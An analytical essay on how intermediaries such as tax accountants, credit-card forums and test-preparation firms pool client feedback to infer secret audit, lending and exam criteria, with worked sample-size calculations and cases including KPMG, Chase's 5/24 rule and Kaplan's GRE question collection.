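# How intermediaries that pool feedback uncover secret criteria, and what this implies for AI learners

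## Secret criteria and the firms that study them

Many institutions judge people by criteria that they keep partly secret. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not publish the formula that ranks tax returns for a possible audit. Lenders protect the details of their credit scores, examiners their questions, and search companies the rules that rank web pages. They usually do this because people who knew the criteria would tailor themselves to them without deserving a better verdict. Businesses have grown up around these secrets, including tax preparers, test-preparation companies and search-optimization firms. Each serves many people whom the same institution judges. By seeing how those clients fare, it can work out much of what the institution keeps secret sooner than any one client could.

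The institution in each of these cases is a measurer, which judges others by some criterion. The measured parties are the people, firms or AI systems that it judges and that gain from a good verdict. The hidden criterion is whatever part of its questions, scoring rule or selection rule the measurer does not tell them. Feedback is anything a measured party observes that depends on the hidden criterion, such as a score, a refusal, an audit letter or a question remembered from an exam. An intermediary is a firm or adviser that serves many measured parties and sees the feedback each one receives. Pooling means combining that feedback to infer the criterion. An intermediary often has to wait for feedback, but it can sometimes probe, which means deliberately changing an input to see how the verdict responds.

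### Why a measurer hides its criterion

A measurer can seldom observe the quality it cares about. A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, nor can an employer know how well a candidate will work. Both therefore use proxies, which are observable traits that tend to accompany the quality they want. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) lists employers' usual proxies: education, length of experience, test scores, and an interviewer's impression of energy and intelligence.

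The proxy always differs somewhat from the quality, and a person who knows the proxy can exploit the difference. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who hold several credit cards to suit a bank's model, though the cards have nothing to do with their chances of repaying the loan. If enough applicants do this, the number of cards no longer helps the bank predict who will repay. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early computer-science paper on such behaviour, treats it as a consequence of Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure loses its value once people make it their target.

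Keeping a criterion secret avoids telling people how to meet it. This argument for secrecy has worked in practice. When Consumers Union, a US consumer group, tried to see the scoring models of four large insurers, the insurers withheld them by calling them trade secrets and arguing that confidentiality served the public.

Cofone and Strandburg tell that story to argue that the fear of gaming is overblown, because gaming requires several conditions to hold at once. The proxy must be only loosely tied to the quality it stands for. The person being measured must be able to change the proxy, which rules out many cases. A short applicant for a shelf-stocking job who learns that the employer prefers tall people, for example, can do nothing about it. The benefit of a better verdict must also outweigh the drawbacks of the change. If an algorithm flags travellers who pay cash for a last-minute plane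 ticket, a drug courier could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but paying cash and booking late may have been what kept the courier's business hidden. And when a model combines many features in complicated ways, a person would have to understand the combination and then change many features together.

That last obstacle is serious for somebody acting alone, but less so for an intermediary's client, who does not have to understand the model. The intermediary only has to work out the model once and can then use what it learned to advise all its clients. The client still has to do the work of making the changes.

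### Questions, rules and draws

Hidden criteria come in different kinds, and they do not leak in the same way.

The simplest case is a stock of questions. Many computerized tests draw each candidate's questions from an item pool, a store that the examiner reuses. Each candidate remembers a few of them, so an organization can gradually collect the pool by debriefing enough candidates, or by sending its own people to sit the exam, as the test-preparation company Kaplan once did. This takes little reasoning, because a remembered question is useful as it is for as long as the examiner keeps using it.

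A fixed scoring or selection rule is harder to uncover because outsiders never see any part of it. Examples are the secret formula the IRS uses to give each tax return a number called its DIF score, and the rule a search engine uses to rank pages. Outsiders see only the inputs and results, and have to infer the rule from those. They can do this because, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, an unmodified model returns the same result whenever it receives the same input. A human judge who notices that every defendant has started wearing a suit can begin to discount suits, but a fixed formula doesn't adjust in this way, so a lesson from one client's case also holds for the next.

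When selection is random, pooling feedback can reveal the odds but not who will be picked. The United States, for example, gives out some visas by lottery, picking at random among the applicants from each country. If a tax authority chose 2 percent of returns for audit in the same way, an adviser who had seen the outcomes of 10,000 returns could estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. But the best forecast for a particular client's return next year would still be a 2 percent chance of audit, however many outcomes the adviser had seen.

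Knowing the odds can help a client, who may decide that a 2 percent risk is worth running. But a measurer can publish the odds and still keep some protection against gaming. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies measurers that pick at random from a mixture of rules, and finds that this discourages gaming even when everyone knows the mixture. The drawback is that two people in identical positions may get different verdicts.

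Real measurers often combine a rule with random selection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of US audit firms, selects most of its targets by confidential analysis and an undisclosed number at random. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) describes how the accounting professor Min Shen and three co-authors inferred the rule from outside. They used the visitor log of the public database where US companies file their accounts, tracing internet addresses to the PCAOB to see which companies' filings its staff had opened between 2007 and 2016. The staff looked at very large companies almost every year. They were also drawn to companies that had moved from a Big Four audit firm to a smaller one or changed their chief financial officer, though a new chief executive made no difference.

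*Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* then presents a model that makes its predictions from public information alone, without log data. For a sample of Big Four audits, its predictions came close to the PCAOB's actual pattern of searches. Searches are only indirect evidence of inspections, but the two seem to be linked. For audit firms that the PCAOB inspects only every third year, searches of their clients rose by 61 to 132 percent in the inspection years. Shen says the model cannot be perfect, partly because the PCAOB makes some of its picks at random.

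### How an intermediary works

An intermediary collects feedback from its clients, infers the criterion from that feedback, tests the inference on new cases, and sells the result.

Italian accountants show why pooling feedback matters. Italy's tax authority does not disclose how it chooses whom to audit. *Tax Professionals* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2019) reports that it audits only about 1.7 percent of the small-business taxpayers in the study. If everyone had that chance of being audited each year, a shopkeeper would wait nearly sixty years on average for a first audit, and would learn almost nothing from it about how the authority chooses. An accountant with 200 such clients would see three or four audits every year. About 97 percent of the taxpayers in the study use an accountant, so nearly all of them have access to somebody who sees more audits than they do.

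Inference means comparing the clients who got the bad verdict with those who did not, and looking for what sets them apart. This can easily go wrong, partly because clients are not a random sample of the public. Battaglini and colleagues found that taxpayers tend to sort themselves among accountants by how much evasion they and the accountant will tolerate. An adviser whose clients all resemble one another learns about only part of the rule. People can also mistake coincidences for rules. Some users of the dating app Tinder believe that a photo with a pet makes the app show their profile to more people. They may be right, but it would take a test to tell whether this is a rule or a coincidence.

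An intermediary can test its guess about the criteria by predicting verdicts before they arrive and counting how often it is right, or by probing with test cases. How much it can probe depends on the setting. Changing a web page and watching its rank is legal and costs little, but filing a doctored tax return to see whether the authority notices is illegal and expensive.

Intermediaries benefit from selling what they infer to many clients, since an inference costs the same to make whether ten clients use it or ten thousand. Clients may receive it through a course, a piece of software or an accountant's advice. Sometimes the company that does the measuring also sells the insight. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe how FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, charges consumers for insight into what moves their scores. Tinder announced a similar paid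 coaching service but later dropped it. Sax and Wang worry that a company with such a product has a reason to keep its system obscure, because customers wouldn't pay for an explanation of a system they already understood.

People can pool feedback without a firm. Germany's main credit score, the SCHUFA score, is secret, and the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked the public to donate their data so that volunteers could reverse-engineer it. Ghalme and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that secrecy meant to stop people from gaming a rule tends to prompt them to learn it. A standing intermediary has an advantage over a one-off campaign because its clients keep returning with new verdicts.

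### Leaks that need no inference

Secret criteria can also be taken, as happened with the same PCAOB criteria that feature in Shen's work. The case is described in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order of the SEC, the US securities regulator, whose facts KPMG admitted. KPMG, one of the Big Four, had done badly in PCAOB inspections, which found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits examined in 2013. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. KPMG obtained the new list the following year too. Staff reviewed the listed audits and revised the working papers after the firm had already issued its reports, and the inspection results improved substantially. The SEC's announcement, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty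 for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), reports that KPMG settled for $50 million, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal exams.

KPMG had also tried to infer the criteria. In April 2015, the month before Sweet arrived, it hired an outside consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would pick. By September, Sweet was passing the consultant the PCAOB's confidential criteria, so work that might have relied on inference was using stolen information.

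Theft, bribery and hiring insiders can reveal things that pooling cannot. A stolen inspection list, for example, includes any random picks the measurer has already made. A measurer can respond to these methods by guarding its files, watching departing staff and prosecuting. Those measures do nothing against pooling, because the intermediary works from verdicts that the measurer itself gives out.

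### Gaming, improvement and compliance

Once measured parties know the criterion, or can make a fair guess at it, their response may hurt or help the measurer. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as behaviour that changes the measurer's estimate without changing the quality behind it. Their example is a health score that depends on food purchases and a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. One person learns this and starts to exercise and eat well. Another buys carrots but doesn't eat them, and straps the Fitbit to the dog. Both scores go up, but only the first person gets healthier.

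Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the distinction into mathematics. Let Y be the true quality and f the measurer's rule. The improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

the average quality once everyone has adapted, minus the average quality before. If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and add to. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company gains. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise nobody's skill, and the company now has a worse filter. The applicants do exactly the same thing in both cases. The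 difference lies in what causes what, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is as hard as discovering those causes.

This helps with a disagreement between the two pairs of legal scholars. Cofone and Strandburg say that a person who learns how credit scores work, and so starts paying her debts on time, has probably become a better credit risk. Bambauer and Zarsky count home buyers who take up credit cards and dutifully pay them off as gamers, because doing so does not make them more responsible. The behaviour is nearly the same in both cases. Who is right depends on whether a habit of paying on time, begun for the sake of a score, carries over to the mortgage, and no definition of gaming can settle that.

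Intermediaries may also improve compliance. Battaglini and colleagues found that an audit raised the income an Italian taxpayer reported the next year by 7.7 percent. When another client of the same accountant was audited instead, the taxpayer's reported income still rose by 1 percent, and the cumulative effect over three years was 9.7 percent. Audits of similar taxpayers with a different accountant had no such effect, which suggests that the accountant was responsible for the rise. Higher reported income does not prove honesty, but it is what the tax authority wants, and the authority got it because an intermediary passed on news about enforcement.

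A measurer may therefore lose nothing when its criterion becomes known, and *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) argues that the measurer can gain from openness if it uses the right rule. Finding that rule is difficult. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) starts from the assumption, common in this literature, that cheating is generally easier than honest effort. Where that holds, most clients who learn the criterion will cheat unless the measurer makes honest effort worthwhile for them.

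## Why pooled feedback reveals a rule sooner

Working out a hidden criterion takes a certain number of observations, and the time it takes depends on how fast they come in. Call the number needed m. If an intermediary has N clients and each supplies r observations a year, the intermediary collects N·r of them a year, so the time to an answer is about

T = m/(N·r) years.

Suppose it takes 100 verdicts to work out a lender's rule, and each applicant gets one verdict a year. Someone relying only on their own applications (N = 1) would need a century. An adviser with 50 applicants would need two years, and one with 5,000 would need about a week if the applications were spread evenly over the year.

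An observation counts only if the intermediary sees both the verdict and the facts the measurer judged. An accountant who fills in a tax return and later deals with the audit sees both. A web forum full of complaints about refused loans may contain very few usable observations, because most people leave out their income and debts.

### What sets the number of observations

Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs, gives a general account of m. Suppose the verdict is a yes or a no. The adviser wants a guess at the rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, and accepts a small chance δ of ending up with a worse guess than that. If one of the rules the adviser is considering explains every verdict, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to

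(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

a result that Zou (2026) sets out in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of cases for which those rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For a minimum income it is 1, because no minimum can turn away the richer of two applicants and accept the poorer. For a rule that adds up k weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, it is k + 1. A ten-feature credit score therefore takes roughly ten times as many observations as a simple income limit. Precision costs more data too, since halving ε doubles m.

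Noise makes the rule harder to learn. Noise here is anything that affects the verdict but that the adviser can't see, such as a loan officer's mood or a debt the client forgot to mention. With noise, Zou's formula has ε² in place of ε, so for an error of 5 percent, a factor of 1/ε = 20 becomes 1/ε² = 400. *Noise in Classification* (2020) points out that this is the worst case and that everyday problems are rarely so bad.

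There is also a middle ground, which Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) worked out in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Let L* be the share of cases that even the best candidate rule gets wrong. After n observations, a good learner's error exceeds L* by an amount of the order of

√(L*·d/n) + d/n,

leaving out the terms for δ. Without noise the first term disappears, and cutting the error tenfold takes ten times the data. When L* is large the first term dominates, and the same improvement takes a hundred times the data.

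The kind of noise also matters. If each verdict has a fixed chance β, below one half, of being wrong at random, the number of observations needed, m, still grows with 1/ε. The formulas in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) imply that this noise multiplies m by about 1/(1 − 2β). If a lender's clerks get one decision in ten wrong at random, learning the lender's rule takes only about 1.25 times as many observations as it would without those errors.

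These formulas describe how m grows but are little use for predicting its actual value. For example, the guarantee that Mathiasen and colleagues prove includes a multiplier of 200 million. Starting from a specific question is a better way to get a usable number.

### One accountant and a large chain

Italian tax audits offer such a question. The 1.7 percent audit rate already mentioned comes from the 2019 draft of a study by Battaglini and colleagues, in which the average accountant has 29 sole proprietors as clients. The later draft, *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020), covers the whole country instead of seven regions and reports an audit rate of 1.9 percent and an average of 31 such clients. The calculation here uses 1.7 percent and 31, but using the other figures would change the result little. Accountants also serve companies and other individuals,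 so they have more clients than these figures show.

If every return has the same chance of an audit, a taxpayer can expect to wait nearly sixty years for one, while an accountant with 31 clients can expect to see 0.53 a year, or about one every two years. In both drafts, roughly half of the accountants had no client audited in a given year.

Seeing an occasional audit is still a long way from knowing the rule. Suppose the accountant suspects that high travel expenses double the risk, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent. A standard formula gives the number of returns needed in each group, those with high travel expenses and those without:

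n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The two rates are p₁ = 0.017 and p₂ = 0.034. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. This requires about 1,350 returns per group, or 2,700 in all. Someone with 31 clients would need 87 years to collect them. A chain of tax offices with 100,000 clients would need a single season and less than 3 percent of its returns.

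That assumes half the clients have high travel expenses. If only one in twenty does, the comparison takes about 18,300 returns in all, which is nearly 600 years for the accountant but still one season for the chain.

An adviser also usually won't know which feature to suspect. The 2020 draft models audits with 158 variables. Testing 158 irrelevant features one by one, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would produce about eight false alarms on average. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent by 158, which raises the number of returns needed from 2,700 to about 6,800. The accountant would need about 220 years to reach that number, but the chain can reach it easily, so it can search for features that nobody had thought to suspect.

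The formula for T leaves out the delay between filing and audit. Italy's tax authority can audit a return for up to five years after filing, and the audited returns in the 2019 draft were 3.9 years old on average. A newly founded chain would therefore wait years for most of the verdicts on its first season. An established chain has an advantage because this year's audits cover returns it prepared earlier and still has on file.

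### Probing instead of waiting

An adviser who chooses which cases to submit, instead of only waiting for verdicts, can reduce m a great deal. Suppose a lender turns down everyone below some income between zero and $100,000. The adviser first submits an application with an income of $50,000. If the lender approves it, the adviser tries $25,000 next; if not, $75,000. Each answer halves the range where the limit could be. After seven trials the remaining range is $100,000/128, or about $780, which is less than 1 percent of the original.

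Applicants who turn up at random are much less informative, because most have incomes far from the limit. If their incomes are spread evenly, it typically takes about 200 applicants to narrow the gap between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one to 1 percent of the range. To narrow it to a fraction ε of the range, bisection needs about log₂(1/ε) trials, while waiting for random applicants takes a number proportional to 1/ε.

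Bisection has to go one step at a time, which is slow if each verdict takes months. Pooling saves time by letting clients test different incomes at once. Nine clients who apply at evenly spaced incomes divide the range into ten parts in one round, and a second round of nine divides the part containing the cutoff into ten again. This takes 18 trials instead of seven, but only two rounds. With 99 clients, one round is enough.

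These savings depend on reliable feedback. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that binary search works badly with even a little noise. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the chance that all seven are right is only 48 percent, and an early wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. Running each trial five times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance of success to 94 percent but requires 35 trials. It also works only if the errors are independent. If the lender is reacting to something in the applicant's file that the adviser can't see, five identical applications will probably get the same misleading answer.

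*Active Learning* describes computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta's result that learning a rule with two or more features can, in the worst case, require a number of trials proportional to 1/ε. This can happen when the rule gives almost everyone the same verdict. If a tax formula flags one odd combination of deductions that appears in one return out of a thousand, a long series of unflagged returns reveals hardly anything about which combination it is.

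An adviser may not need to find the exact boundary, though. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, shows that if a learner can abstain on uncertain cases for a small penalty, choosing which cases to have labeled greatly reduces the number of labels it needs, even without assuming low noise. Human advisers can similarly tell clients to stay well away from a doubtful area. A client who wants a safe tax return, for instance, only has to know which deductions are clearly safe.

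### More observations, or fewer needed

Under the formula T = m/(N·r), a collective uncovers a secret rule sooner because it gathers more observations per year, and a more capable learner does so because it needs fewer. Halving m reduces T as much as doubling N, and the two effects multiply, so a learner that needs a tenth of the data and has ten times the clients finds the rule in a hundredth of the time.

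For a fixed set of candidate rules and a given amount of data, even the most skilled learner faces a minimum worst-case error. The lower bound that Mathiasen and colleagues match applies to any method. A more capable learner can, however, begin with a smaller set of candidates. A former loan officer, for example, already knows which details lenders tend to look at and doesn't have to test the rest. Such a learner may also choose better probes or learn more from each verdict. A learner can get as much information from one refusal letter that gives a reason as from many that don't.

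### The 5/24 rule

In one well-documented case, customers of Chase, a large US bank, found a simple threshold by comparing their experiences. Chase offers generous sign-up bonuses on its credit cards. The opening bonus on one card, the Sapphire Reserve, was worth as much as $1,500 in travel, according to Cannon and Soucy's *When Chase Put the ‘5/24’ Credit Card Rule in Writing … Briefly*. Some customers, known as churners, open cards for the bonus and then abandon them. Around May 2015, Chase began using an unpublished rule to turn down people with good credit who had recently opened many cards, including cards from other banks.

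Chase's refusal letters cited too many recent inquiries or applications. In *Chase Tightening The Clamps On Applicants With Lots Of Recent Inquiries?*, the card blog Doctor of Credit asked readers whether Chase had approved them and how many cards they had applied for in two years. The blog at first guessed that only the wording of the letters had changed, because a similar request on Reddit had turned up nothing unusual and people are more likely to post after a refusal than after an approval. That guess was wrong, but the blog was right to worry about lopsided reports, since refusals alone can't show where approvals stop.

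*Is Chase Getting More Strict with Credit Card Applications?* (Deals We Like, 2015) describes an application for a Chase card made partly as a test. Chase rejected it. An agent explained by phone that the bank counted inquiries from all lenders over the past two years, but would not or could not give the limit. The applicant then read reports on FlyerTalk, a travellers' forum, and settled on "4-5" as the limit.

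On 16 June 2015 a FlyerTalk moderator, nsx, in *Chase crackdown on churners*, gave the reported criterion as more than five applications to any bank in 24 months. It was unclear whether this also covered cards that Chase issues with partners such as Southwest Airlines. nsx asked members to report the type of card, their number of applications and the result. This made the reports more useful as evidence, because they paired each decision with the number of applications and included approvals as well as refusals. Within three days a member with 16 earlier applications reported an approval for a Southwest card. If a bank applies a limit of five strictly, one such report is enough to show that the limit does not cover the card.

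It took about a month to get from the first refusals to a nearly correct rule. Doctor of Credit's *Chase Credit Card Churning* used the name "the 5/24 rule" and listed partner cards as exempt. The trade press followed with Skift's *Banks Clamp Down on Award Credit Cards as Points Community Contracts* (2016), which cited the blog. Later in 2016 Chase itself briefly confirmed the rule. Cannon and Soucy report that a note on the Sapphire Reserve application page ruled out anyone who had opened five or more bank cards in the past 24 months. Chase removed the note on 1 September. The forum's version had been slightly wrong, since the bank counted cards opened rather than applications, and five cards were enough for a refusal.

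The number five may have leaked from the bank rather than been inferred from customers' reports. On a forum run by myFICO, FICO's consumer site, an anonymous customer reported in *POLICY CHANGE -CHASE* that a banker at a local branch had explained the limit, the two-year window and the exemption for partner cards. The finer details seem more likely to have come from pooling. A later guide by Doctor of Credit cites individual customers' reports for many of its points. For example, cards that work in only one store did not count, but being an authorised user on somebody else's card did. Customers' reports still disagreed by a month about when an old card stops counting.

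A lone churner could not easily have found the limit by bisection, because the number of cards someone has opened in the past two years is hard to adjust and can take two years to bring down. But the forum's members already had very different numbers of recent cards, so their reports worked like parallel trials that nobody had to arrange.

The same method is still in use. In *Can former Chase Sapphire Preferred cardholders qualify for the 100,000-point bonus?*, Hull (2026) draws on customer reports collected by The Points Guy, a website about card rewards. The reports suggest that some people who gave up the card long ago may be able to earn its welcome bonus again.

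### What pooling cannot speed up

Clients who resemble one another add less than their number suggests. If ρ is the correlation between any two clients' outcomes, N clients are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Italian accountants show how such correlation can arise. In the 2019 draft, 68 percent of an accountant's clients were in a single municipality, and provincial branches of the tax authority had some freedom in how they worked. The 2020 draft adds that Italy's financial police run audit campaigns against particular professions, such as dentists. An accountant whose 31 clients are all dentists in one town might see several audits in one year, and learn from them only that there had been a campaign.

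Even a small correlation between clients' outcomes greatly reduces a large firm's advantage. With ρ = 0.01, the accountant's 31 clients provide as much information as 24 independent ones, but the chain's 100,000 provide only as much as 100. An advantage of more than 3,000 to one shrinks to about four to one. More clients of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A chain can do better by spreading across regions and trades, where outcomes are less correlated. It can also compare clients within the same office, so a local campaign affects both sides of the comparison.

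Rules also change. If a measurer keeps a rule for V years, an intermediary has to collect m observations within that time, so it needs at least m/(r·V) clients. For the audit comparison that needed 2,700 returns, it would need 900 clients if the rule lasted three years. An accountant with 31 clients can never collect enough current returns, because the early ones go out of date before the later ones arrive.

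Customers who had learned Chase's 5/24 rule also had to check whether it still applied. One Mile at a Time's *Is Chase No Longer Enforcing The 5/24 Rule?* gathered reports that Chase had stopped applying it consistently from about April 2023, and asked readers for more. *Chase's 5/24 rule* (Moffitt, August 2026) still treats it as a real obstacle. Checking an old rule usually takes less work than finding a new one, since a few approvals above the limit are enough to raise doubts. Many more are needed to tell whether Chase has abandoned the rule or only makes occasional exceptions.

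However many clients an intermediary has, it still cannot predict a random pick.

### Who pays for the learning

An intermediary can spread the cost of working out a rule among its clients. Suppose an analysis of audit patterns costs $50,000 and the result is worth $20 to each taxpayer. No taxpayer would pay for it alone, but for a tax-preparation chain with 100,000 clients, it costs 50 cents per client and is worth $2 million to them in total.

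Professional advisers also get much of their data from verdicts they see in their ordinary work, while a forum relies on people who take the trouble to report, mostly for the benefit of strangers. Advisers have a reason to share what they see, too. Battaglini and colleagues found that taxpayers were less likely to leave an accountant after an audit of another client, and interpret this as a sign that clients value the information.

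Some intermediaries don't charge their users. The Points Guy explains the 5/24 rule for free and discloses that its card partners pay it when readers get approved through the site, so it benefits when readers know which applications will succeed. Deals We Like, which also discloses affiliate links, advised newcomers to apply for Chase's cards before cards from other banks used up their 5/24 limit.

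A firm that charges for an inference has more reason to be discreet. If the measurer notices that outsiders have found the rule, it may change the rule, which would make the firm's product worthless. But the firm needs many clients to spread the cost, which makes its work harder to hide. For example, a tax authority that sees thousands of taxpayers claim just under the same amount can guess that somebody has found the threshold.

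Blogs and forums give up this protection, since a bank can read them as easily as its customers can. Doctor of Credit suspected that lenders keep their refusal letters vague because specific reasons would help readers like its own. Yet Chase had little to fear from people who knew the basic 5/24 rule. The straightforward way to satisfy it is to open fewer cards, and a Chase spokeswoman told Cannon and Soucy that the bank wanted customers who would stay for a long time. Chase had more reason to worry about loopholes. Doctor of Credit pointed out in its guide that many business cards don't appear on a personal credit report, so a customer could in theory hold ten of them without using any of the five places. Chase could close such a loophole once it knew about it, so an adviser who had found one would have had good reason to share it only with paying clients.

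## Test-preparation companies and reused questions

Test-preparation companies can collect exam questions from people who remember them, whereas Chase's customers had to infer the 5/24 rule from one another's approvals and refusals. The best-documented attempt to collect questions from memory was in 1994, when Kaplan, then the world's largest test-preparation company, sent employees to take the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which US graduate schools use to select students.

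### The Kaplan case

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive computer version of the GRE in November 1993. An adaptive test follows each right answer with a harder question and each wrong answer with an easier one. ETS expected this to give every candidate a different exam, so it let people take the test on almost any day. The paper version had new questions each time but was available only four times a year.

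*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, quotes internal ETS documents that came out in court. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers worried that candidates would describe questions to friends or a coaching school, and that a group might combine what its members remembered. ETS nevertheless relied on a single item pool until September 1994, although in May of that year it had assured a New York State Senate committee that it was using many pools at once.

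J. Frederick Motz (1997), the judge in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, reconstructed what Kaplan did. In August 1994 Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, took the test and had three colleagues take it too. The colleagues testified that they went to get a feel for the format, but Ferreira said their reports made him doubt that the question pool was large enough. He sent three more employees between 28 October and 15 November. ETS had switched to a second pool at the beginning of October, so these three did not see the August questions, but their own questions overlapped heavily. Another fifteen employees took the test in different parts of the country over the next few weeks, and Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions from what these 18 people remembered. The usual count of 22 employees includes the four who went in August and saw only the old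 pool.

Accounts differ on how much of the test Kaplan recovered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan told ETS that it had 70 to 80 percent of the questions. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) mentions only "portions of the test". A Kaplan spokeswoman later told The Daily Pennsylvanian that someone who took the exam twice in six months would know half the questions the second time. An ETS spokesman told the same newspaper there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorizing questions.

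ETS's president, Nancy Cole, contradicted him in a deposition quoted by FairTest. She conceded that in November 1994 one or two good memorizers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. She was concerned that so few people had produced so many questions and that their tests had so much in common.

If the list of 200 covered 70 to 80 percent of the pool, the pool held only 250 to 290 questions, and each of the 18 employees remembered roughly 20. These numbers are plausible, but Kaplan had reasons to exaggerate. Cole pointed out that computer tests would force coaching firms to hold more classes and buy equipment. Motz thought a jury could find that Kaplan was behind in preparing its own courses for such tests and wanted to delay them. Ferreira told reporters that his people had done nothing an ordinary student couldn't do, which Motz considered misleading, given how organized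 the effort was. The list is better evidence than Kaplan's percentages, because ETS could compare it with its own files.

Cole received the list on 10 December. She allegedly replied that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees, who found them still in use. ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December and offered it only two or three weeks a month for most of the following year. It also began rotating question pools and sped up work on new ones. In February 1995 The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that ETS had put off the end of the paper GRE from 1997 to 1999. Kaplan took credit for the delay, while ETS said it wanted to give students more flexibility.

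ETS also sued Kaplan, mainly for breach of copyright. Kaplan had shown the questions to nobody except ETS, and Motz wrote that merely reporting the problem would have been lawful. But Kaplan had hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of more than 80 colleges and universities, and advertised its research skills. In June 1997 Motz dismissed the other claims and left the copyright claim for a trial, which never took place. Viadero (1998) reports in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan agreed in January 1998 to pay $150,000 and to stop memorizing and reproducing ETS questions. Kaplan did not admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged that some of its actions had been inappropriate and that it had lacked concrete evidence of widespread cheating.

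Kaplan could hardly have used the questions in its courses. Motz noted that ETS would have found out and sued. The US medical schools' association had already sued a coach who took its admission test eight times, a case described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*. A well-known company that teaches thousands of students cannot easily hide its course material from the examiner. Sellers who hide their identity, or work where the examiner cannot easily sue, face less risk of a lawsuit.

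### How fast a pool leaks

A short formula shows how a few people can recover so much. Suppose the pool holds n questions and each candidate remembers r of them, chosen at random. The chance that one candidate does not remember a particular question is 1 − r/n. The chance that none of k candidates remembers it is (1 − r/n)^k, so the expected share of the pool that they recover together is

1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

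If a test draws 30 questions from a hypothetical pool of 500 and each candidate remembers 15, one candidate recovers 3 percent of the pool. Twenty-two candidates recover 1 − 0.97^22, or 49 percent, because many of the 330 questions they recall are duplicates. If they could divide up the work without overlap, they would recover 330 different questions, or 66 percent. Ferreira told the Los Angeles Times that Kaplan had not tried to be that efficient, although it could have told each employee to memorize ten questions.

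That calculation assumes that the computer uses all the questions equally often, which an ordinary adaptive test does not do. Everyone starts with a question of medium difficulty, and the computer then chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about the candidate's ability. Some questions reveal much more than others, so the computer uses them more often.

Suppose 100 popular questions make up 80 percent of every test, and therefore 12 of the 15 questions that each candidate remembers. The chance that a given candidate remembers a particular popular question is now 12 percent. For each of the other 400 it is only 0.75 percent. After 22 candidates, the group has 94 percent of the popular questions and 15 percent of the rest. The share of the next candidate's test that the group has already seen is

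0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 15% ≈ 78%.

The whole list covers only 31 percent of the pool, less than the 49 percent in the first calculation, but it is far more useful to the next candidate. This may also explain some of the disagreement about Kaplan's results, because the percentage of the pool that a list covers can be very different from the percentage of the next test that it covers.

| Candidates who share what they remember | Next test already seen, with even use | Next test already seen, with 100 popular questions |
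|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 8 | 22% | 52% |
| 22 | 49% | 78% |
| 50 | 78% | 86% |

If some questions are used more often than others, eight candidates are enough to expose half of the next test, compared with 23 if all questions are used equally often. The difference shrinks in larger groups, because once a group has collected nearly all the popular questions, more candidates can only add rare ones.

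### Exposure limits and multiple pools

An obvious remedy is to limit how often the computer may use any one question. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the widely used Sympson-Hetter method, which caps the share of candidates who may see a question, for example at 20 percent. A 30-question test would then need a pool of at least 150 questions.

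Limiting how often each question appears only partly reduces exposure. In the invented pool, each popular question appears in 24 percent of tests. A limit of 20 percent would cut the popular questions in each test from 24 to 20 and leave ten places for the others. If candidates still remember half of what they see, 22 candidates would then expose about 68 percent of the next test instead of 78 percent. Perfectly even use would show each question to only 6 percent of candidates and reduce the exposed share to 49 percent. It would also make the test somewhat less precise, because the computer would more often have to skip the most informative question.

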